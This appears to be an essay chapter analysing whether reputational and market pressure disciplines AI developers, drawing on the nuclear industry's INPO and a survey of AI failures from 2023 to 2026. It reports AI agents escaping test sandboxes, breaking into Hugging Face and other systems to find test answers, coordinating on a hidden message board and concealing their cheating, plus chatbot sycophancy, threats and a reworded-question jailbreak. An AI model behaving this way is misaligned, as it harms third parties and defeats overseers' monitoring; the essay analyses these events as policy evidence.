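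Anthropic warns in its prospectus that an incident at another company could harm the whole industry, and other AI developers have reason to expect the same. This gives each developer an interest in its rivals' safety. It doesn't necessarily make any of them safer, because the company that causes a scandal suffers only part of the resulting harm.

Suppose a scandal at any one of five developers would cost each of them $10 billion, and one developer could spend $1 billion to reduce the chance of a scandal by five percentage points. That would save the five companies $2.5 billion between them, but the one that paid would save only $0.5 billion, so it would have no reason to do it. The other four would gain $2 billion, so they could profitably pay for the precaution themselves or put pressure on the first company, but each would prefer that the other three do this.

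A shared reputation also reduces the reward for being careful. BMW, for example, lost sales even though it hadn't cheated. If customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful developer can't charge the premium that Klein and Leffler's theory relies on.

### How nuclear operators came to police each other

The American nuclear industry partly overcame this problem. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators realised that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO helped to transform the industry. Rees found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling.

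INPO inspects plants, gives their operators report cards and spreads good practice. It relies mostly on peer pressure, helped by its connection to the operators' jointly owned insurer. Trout reports that it could also be ruthless. When one company wouldn't improve, INPO gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (the federal regulator) damaging information about it, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

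INPO is the best example of an industry protecting its shared reputation, but it worked partly because the regulator could take away an operator's licence. Askell and colleagues contrast INPO with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's attempt to regulate itself, which researchers generally consider less successful. They suggest that the difference may be INPO's agreement with a regulator that can monitor it and impose serious penalties.

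The operators also didn't act until after the accident at Three Mile Island. A 1975 change to the law had already required them to help pay, after the fact, for a major accident at any plant in the country, but Trout points out that this didn't lead them to set up an effective system for policing each other. An industry whose first serious accident was an existential disaster would have no chance to respond.

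Concern for a shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had built the reactor, embarrassing details about both companies' behavior began to emerge. According to Trout, other nuclear companies pressed the two to end the case, and they abruptly settled out of court. The settlement protected the industry's reputation, but the public may have learned less about the accident as a result.

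### Whether AI developers are in the same position

AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in some ways. There are only a few frontier developers, the public already distrusts the technology, and most people would struggle to explain how one company's model differs from another's. A dramatic accident at one developer could easily turn people against all of them. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima strengthened opposition to nuclear power in other countries, including Germany and Switzerland.

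The biggest difference is that nuclear operators had little reason to compete with each other. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania lost no customers by teaching a company in California how to run a reactor safely. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses, and details of how one tests its models could help the other build better models. Each might also hope to gain customers from an accident at the other, as some German carmakers did from Volkswagen.

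AI developers also have no equivalent of the operating licence. An industry inspector could complain to the government about a developer that ignored it, but no American regulator has the settled power to close a frontier developer as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. The developers have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on managing serious risks, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it could do what INPO does.

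Even developers that cared only about the public good would benefit from checking each other's decisions. Suppose ten of them each have a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe. The chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Fear for the industry's reputation won't stop a company that believes its system is safe, but an inspector from another company might notice the mistake.

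Tan expects that a warning shot would do little to slow the race to AGI, because it would make players more afraid of ruin without changing who gets the prize. Nuclear operators did change after Three Mile Island, but they weren't competing for a prize that only one of them could win. If AI remains an ordinary business with several successful companies, a similar accident could well lead to something like INPO. But if the companies think the winner will take everything, an accident would probably change little unless it led to new laws.

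### Journalists as regulators

Customers might punish the right company more often if they knew more about which developers were careful. Journalists can provide some of that information. They can't fine a company or close it, but their stories can drive away customers, so researchers have started to ask whether the media could act as a "soft" regulator. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) studies the media's role with game theory and language models, and *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) also uses game theory.

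The testing game from the start of this section illustrates when this could work. Suppose a critical story would cost a developer $10 billion, and journalists publish one on 70% of developers that skip their tests and, by mistake, on 20% of those that don't. Skipping the tests then costs a developer an extra (0.7 − 0.2) × 10 = $5 billion on average, which is more than the $4 billion needed to make each company test whatever its rival does.

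If journalists wrongly accused careful developers half the time, the extra cost would be only $2 billion, and both companies would skip their tests. More coverage doesn't help if journalists criticize careful and careless developers equally. Accurate coverage doesn't help either if customers don't act on it. If half of them ignored the stories, the $5 billion would fall to $2.5 billion, which is also too little to make the companies test.

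Good reporting on AI requires technical knowledge and sources inside the companies, so it costs much more to produce than an inaccurate story about a frightening chatbot. Readers who never pay for good reporting still benefit when it makes a developer more careful, so newspapers may do less of it than would be worthwhile.

A developer's losses also depend on whom people blame. If a story turned customers against AI in general, five equally large developers might share the $10 billion loss, so the one at fault would lose $2 billion. Even with the more accurate journalists, skipping the tests would then cost it an extra $1 billion on average, a quarter of the amount needed to make it run the tests regardless of what its rival did.

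## What happened to AI companies after public failures, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, Google's owner, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advert showed Google's new chatbot, Bard, making a factual error. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Journalists pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day.

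The earlier mistake hurt nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers, and four months later OpenAI was raising money at a far higher valuation than in the spring. The table compares these two failures with three that happened in the years between them.

| Failure | Who it harmed | What the company lost within days | Where it stood months later | What it changed |
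|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard gets a fact wrong in an advert (February 2023) | Nobody directly | About $100 billion of Alphabet's market value | Shares back above their old price by May | Brought in outside testers |
| Google's Gemini draws historically absurd pictures of people (February 2024) | Nobody directly, though the pictures offended many people | About $90 billion of Alphabet's market value | Shares back above their old price within a month | Stopped drawing people for about six months |
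| ChatGPT flatters its users (April 2025) | Users, especially vulnerable ones | No visible loss | Over 800 million weekly users by October, up from about 500 million | Withdrew the update and began testing for flattery |
| Grok praises Hitler (July 2025) | Jewish people and others it insulted | Possibly a deal with the US government | Won a Pentagon contract and a federal purchasing deal | Deleted the posts and rewrote the chatbot's instructions |
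| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Another company and some account holders elsewhere | No reported loss of customers, but a pause in some training | Worth $1.25 trillion in November, up from about $850 billion in March | Extended monitoring to internal tests |

### Google's two bad days

Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before Alphabet's shares fell. Investors already worried that Google might lose its dominance in search, the source of most of its revenue. The Nasdaq also fell 1.7% on the day Alphabet's shares dropped, so only about six percentage points of the drop were specific to Alphabet. Investors probably cared less about the telescope error than about the sign that Google had fallen behind.

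Microsoft suffered less. People found invented figures in its own launch demonstration within a week, but its shares barely moved. Its Bing chatbot also told a user it could blackmail and threaten them. The chatbot tended to misbehave in long conversations, so Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation. Four days later, Microsoft began to relax the limit because users wanted longer chats.

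A year later, Bard's successor, Gemini, sometimes drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms when users asked for German soldiers from 1943. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped it from drawing people. Alphabet's shares hardly moved while the pictures were spreading, then fell 4.4% the following Monday. By 18 March they had more than recovered, helped by a report that Apple might put Gemini in iPhones.

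An event study covers only the first few days, so it would record both episodes as very large losses. The recoveries don't prove that the losses were temporary, because the shares might have risen further without the mistakes. But neither episode did Alphabet any obvious lasting damage.

### Flattery and insults

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it so eager to please that it would endorse people's anger or encourage impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Users who tried the new version before its release liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

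Ridicule on social media helped get the update withdrawn within days, which counts in favour of market discipline. But the commercial signals before the release had been misleadingly positive, and the people who noticed the problem were testers employed to find faults.

Some customers did not want less flattery. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less inclined to flatter. So many people complained about losing the older model that OpenAI restored access to it for paying users within days.

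On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic insults on the social network X. xAI had recently instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company deleted the posts, changed the instructions and apologised.

Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had presumably chosen the companies earlier, but it didn't drop xAI. Wired reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned deal because of the posts, and later that the White House had told officials to put Grok back. In September the agency agreed a price of 42 cents per federal organisation for the use of Grok over the next 18 months.

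If Wired's account is right, offensive posts cost xAI some business for about two months, until politicians intervened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models, so a more destructive attack could have spread widely.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and the agents behind the break-in were looking for answers to the test. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated the incident. At a Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter of METR said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 700 took part in the break-in, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI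 Hack*, 2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline:

- Late May: a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. The people who led the response in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.
- 5 July: after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests.
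- 10 to 13 July: the agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it.
- 19 and 20 July: an alarm went off at OpenAI, which then traced the attack to its own models.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks between the first signs and the break-in. After finding a security problem, it also restarted the tests without understanding how serious the problem was.

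Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI for helping with the investigation. Within a week, he was also asking OpenAI to publish a full record of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

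OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in the third quarter, so $100 million was less than one day's revenue. Even if OpenAI had agreed immediately, that amount would have been a very small penalty for what the company called an unprecedented incident.

OpenAI later partly met the first demand. Other AI executives had also called for a fuller account, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI followed its original announcement with what Fortune (2026) described as a seven-bullet update. On 26 August it published a technical report and extracts from the agents' messages and reasoning. METR and Redwood published their independent findings the same day.

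The break-in doesn't seem to have ruined Hugging Face's prospects. On 3 September, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026). Delangue said that open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources. KEYT reports that investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023 and that it had since turned down an investment that valued it at $7 billion. The higher sale price would make it harder for Hugging Face's owners to show in court that the attack had cost them a lot of money.

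Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an AI safety group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September (Liu, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, ABC News, 2026). The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". If the group wins, OpenAI may have to change how it tests its models, but the judgment itself would not cost it money because the group isn't asking for damages.

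### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its products or its customers' data, so a business that used ChatGPT to write reports could keep using it, much as drivers could keep buying BP's petrol after Deepwater Horizon.

OpenAI's business grew quickly in the following months. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that annualised revenue reached $50 billion in the third quarter, 77% more than a year earlier. Sales to businesses more than doubled. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said growth had been slow in the first half of the year and picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, although a more capable, unreleased model did most of it.

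OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September, about half as many again as a year earlier.

Investors also stayed with OpenAI. Days after the disclosure, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee roughly $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre, according to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 27 2026* (2026). Talks that large had presumably begun before the break-in, but they apparently continued after it. In November, OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% above its March valuation.

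These figures can't rule out a substantial loss. Suppose the break-in reduced OpenAI's revenue by 5%. Without it, revenue would have been $52.6 billion instead of $50 billion, and would have grown by 86% instead of 77%. An outsider who saw only the 77% couldn't tell that any revenue had been lost. The valuation could likewise have risen sharply between March and July, fallen after the break-in, and still been higher in November than in March.

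But investors did react to news about OpenAI's revenue. On 1 October, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported talks that would value the company at up to $1.4 trillion, and put its annual revenue at nearly $70 billion. A week later, the Financial Times reported that the revenue was actually $50 billion. AI shares fell (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026), and *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the news helped to push the Nasdaq down by 1.25%. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation $150 billion below the $1.4 trillion reported in October.

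The $1.4 trillion was only the most that investors might have agreed to, so the revenue figure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a $20 billion revenue shortfall moved share prices across the industry in one day.

Some investors may have found the break-in encouraging. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that OpenAI had always described its models as dangerous and that investors took this to mean they were powerful. On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that its engineers had already used to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox web browser. The ability to break into computers is worth a lot of money to customers who want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. If investors saw the incident mainly as proof of that ability,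 it could have raised OpenAI's value even though it revealed a danger.

Thickstun's opinion about investors is untested, but it could explain why such an alarming event did so little visible damage to OpenAI's ability to raise money.

### Nowhere safer to go

Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI for a safer company would have struggled to find one. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents at three competitors. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations' systems and that one break-in had gone unnoticed for months. On 5 August, Meta announced that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Days later, researchers found that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had left its test environment to look up answers.

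Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Some of OpenAI's customers may have switched to Anthropic, but safety is a weak explanation for that because both companies had just disclosed break-ins.

The incident also gave customers a reason to want models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face's security team had asked for help with the attack from a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, but the model refused because the request involved hacking. The team instead used an open Chinese model, which it could download and run itself. Within a week, Nvidia and dozens of other companies had formed an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyber defence, as Perrigo reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). An open model can be very useful to a company under attack, but its developer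 can't take it back if it proves dangerous, and criminals can sometimes remove its safeguards.

### Failures that came out late

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had already breached the data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, in June. The government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

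Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anyone who chose OpenAI over a rival in July did so without knowing about most of these cases.

OpenAI may not have known about them all either. In an update to its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its review of past activity was finding a small number of cases in which models had used other people's accounts. It deserves some credit for doing this review and publishing what it found. But a failure that stays secret for three months does a company no reputational or commercial harm during that time, however dangerous it is. Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that many incidents might never become public.

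### What politicians did, and what prompted them

Calls for regulation began within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but Senator Josh Hawley did not open an investigation until 10 September, seven weeks later. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models.

ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers acted when they did in response to both the break-in and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic two days earlier. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

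Coxon's resignation shows how much attention one employee can attract on behalf of people who have no dealings with an AI company. It didn't obviously cost Anthropic any money, and the company completed its record sale of shares ten weeks later.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the hearing on 30 September. Hawley argued there that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause, an idea later included in a bill on hacking by AI agents. Senator Gary Peters warned that the United States could fall behind if it slowed down and China didn't, while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. By early December, Congress had held hearings and proposed laws, but it hadn't made OpenAI pay anything or stop selling a model.

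### Anthropic's losses came from the government

The US government had treated Anthropic much more harshly earlier in the year. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company restricted their military use. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". This also barred defence contractors from using its models in their government work (Fortune, 2026).

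*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models by mid-June. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a court later ruled the designation unlawful retaliation.

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, since the contract was worth at most $200 million. In February Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year. By May the rate was more than $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*, so the company was taking in $200 million in less than two days. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers that each paid Anthropic over $1 million a year.

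The dispute may even have attracted customers. At the end of February, Anthropic's chatbot Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. OpenAI had just made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next. One day of deletions is a poor measure of how many people stayed away, but the episode is some of the clearest evidence that customers will switch AI companies over a principle, at least when the principle is in the news and the alternative is as good.

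The second setback came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Roytburg writes that Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal information about software weaknesses by rewording a question, and had told the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also sells competing models, so it had reasons both to help and to harm the company.

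Anthropic called the problem minor and said that other companies' models would reveal the same things. Dozens of security executives argued in a letter that any model able to write secure code would have this ability.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter for such requests. If Anthropic had sold nothing during those 19 days, it would have lost about $2.4 billion at May's sales rate. The actual loss must have been much smaller, since its older models stayed on sale. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban had barely changed the central estimate of Anthropic's value at its IPO, about $1.1 trillion, but had made very bad outcomes more likely.

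A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The government didn't order OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, even though agents running on that model had taken part.

One reason to treat the two cases differently is that foreigners could use Fable 5 as soon as it went on sale, while OpenAI's agents had been running in an internal test without the safeguards that customers get. But it's hard to believe that a reworded question revealed more danger than a successful attack on a real company. Anthropic was also already feuding with the administration. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, celebrated the June order by boasting that his department had thrown the company out "forever".

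Officials could in principle be much better than customers at punishing dangerous companies, because they can act before anybody gets hurt and on behalf of people who aren't customers. In 2026 officials punished Anthropic twice, once for refusing to remove limits on military use of its models and once for a weakness that its competitors seem to have shared.

### Danger, visibility or politics

In the table, the less dangerous failures tended to bring larger losses. Alphabet lost tens of billions of dollars over two failures that endangered nobody, one of them a mistake about a telescope. OpenAI suffered no measurable loss of business after its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

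That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Alphabet was the only company in the table that was publicly traded at the time. If OpenAI's value had fallen by $100 billion on 21 July, no stock exchange would have recorded it. Five famous cases are also too few to establish a pattern, especially when demand for AI was growing fast enough to hide almost any loss. Meta's disclosure on 5 August 2026 would be a better test, because Meta is publicly traded and its failure resembled OpenAI's. Anthropic is now publicly traded too, so its next serious failure will be much easier to study.

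A failure seems to cause a loss only if the public knows about it, but public knowledge alone is not enough. OpenAI faced no consequences for the Medicare breach while hardly anyone knew about it. People kept signing up for ChatGPT even after the Hugging Face attack made headlines around the world. Among well-known failures, investors seem to have punished those that made them doubt a company's future profits. Bard's error suggested that Google was losing to Microsoft, whereas the Hugging Face attack suggested that OpenAI's models were extremely capable.

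Politics best explains the sudden sales losses. The White House could reportedly restore Grok to a federal deal, and the Commerce Department could take Anthropic's best models off the market in an afternoon.

On this evidence, danger is the weakest explanation for the losses. A developer that used its losses since 2023 to decide where to be careful would check its adverts, avoid offensive images and stay on good terms with the president.

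### What the companies changed

The companies changed some of their practices, and a few of the changes could reduce serious danger. OpenAI began testing models for flattery before release. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the usual measurements looked good. That could be useful for more than flattery, because testers' concerns can now count against favourable results from a trial with users.

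OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack went much further. It paused a form of training on the models it was preparing to release and moved staff to security and safety. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

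OpenAI said that the work had come at significant cost and had delayed its research. The company still released GPT-6 Astra by early November, but the delay was a loss that no law had forced it to accept.

Commercial motives probably played some part in OpenAI's response. It planned to sell shares to the public in 2027, and its fastest-growing customers were businesses, which have to trust its agents with their systems. Responding quickly may also have kept its losses small. Tylenol won back much of its market after its maker introduced safer packaging, and OpenAI's customers might have been less forgiving if it had changed nothing. A company's losses after a good response therefore understate what it could have lost by responding badly.

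But OpenAI also had other motives. Its managers and staff had reason to be frightened by what the agents did, politicians were asking questions, and the company says it added some of the new safeguards because of GPT-6 Astra's abilities. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the spending each motive explains.

The fear of losses had less effect before July. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It later calculated that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In another experiment, it gave the models the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, and attacks on infrastructure became over 100 times less likely. OpenAI had included those protections in its product but not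 in a test that could harm people who weren't its customers.
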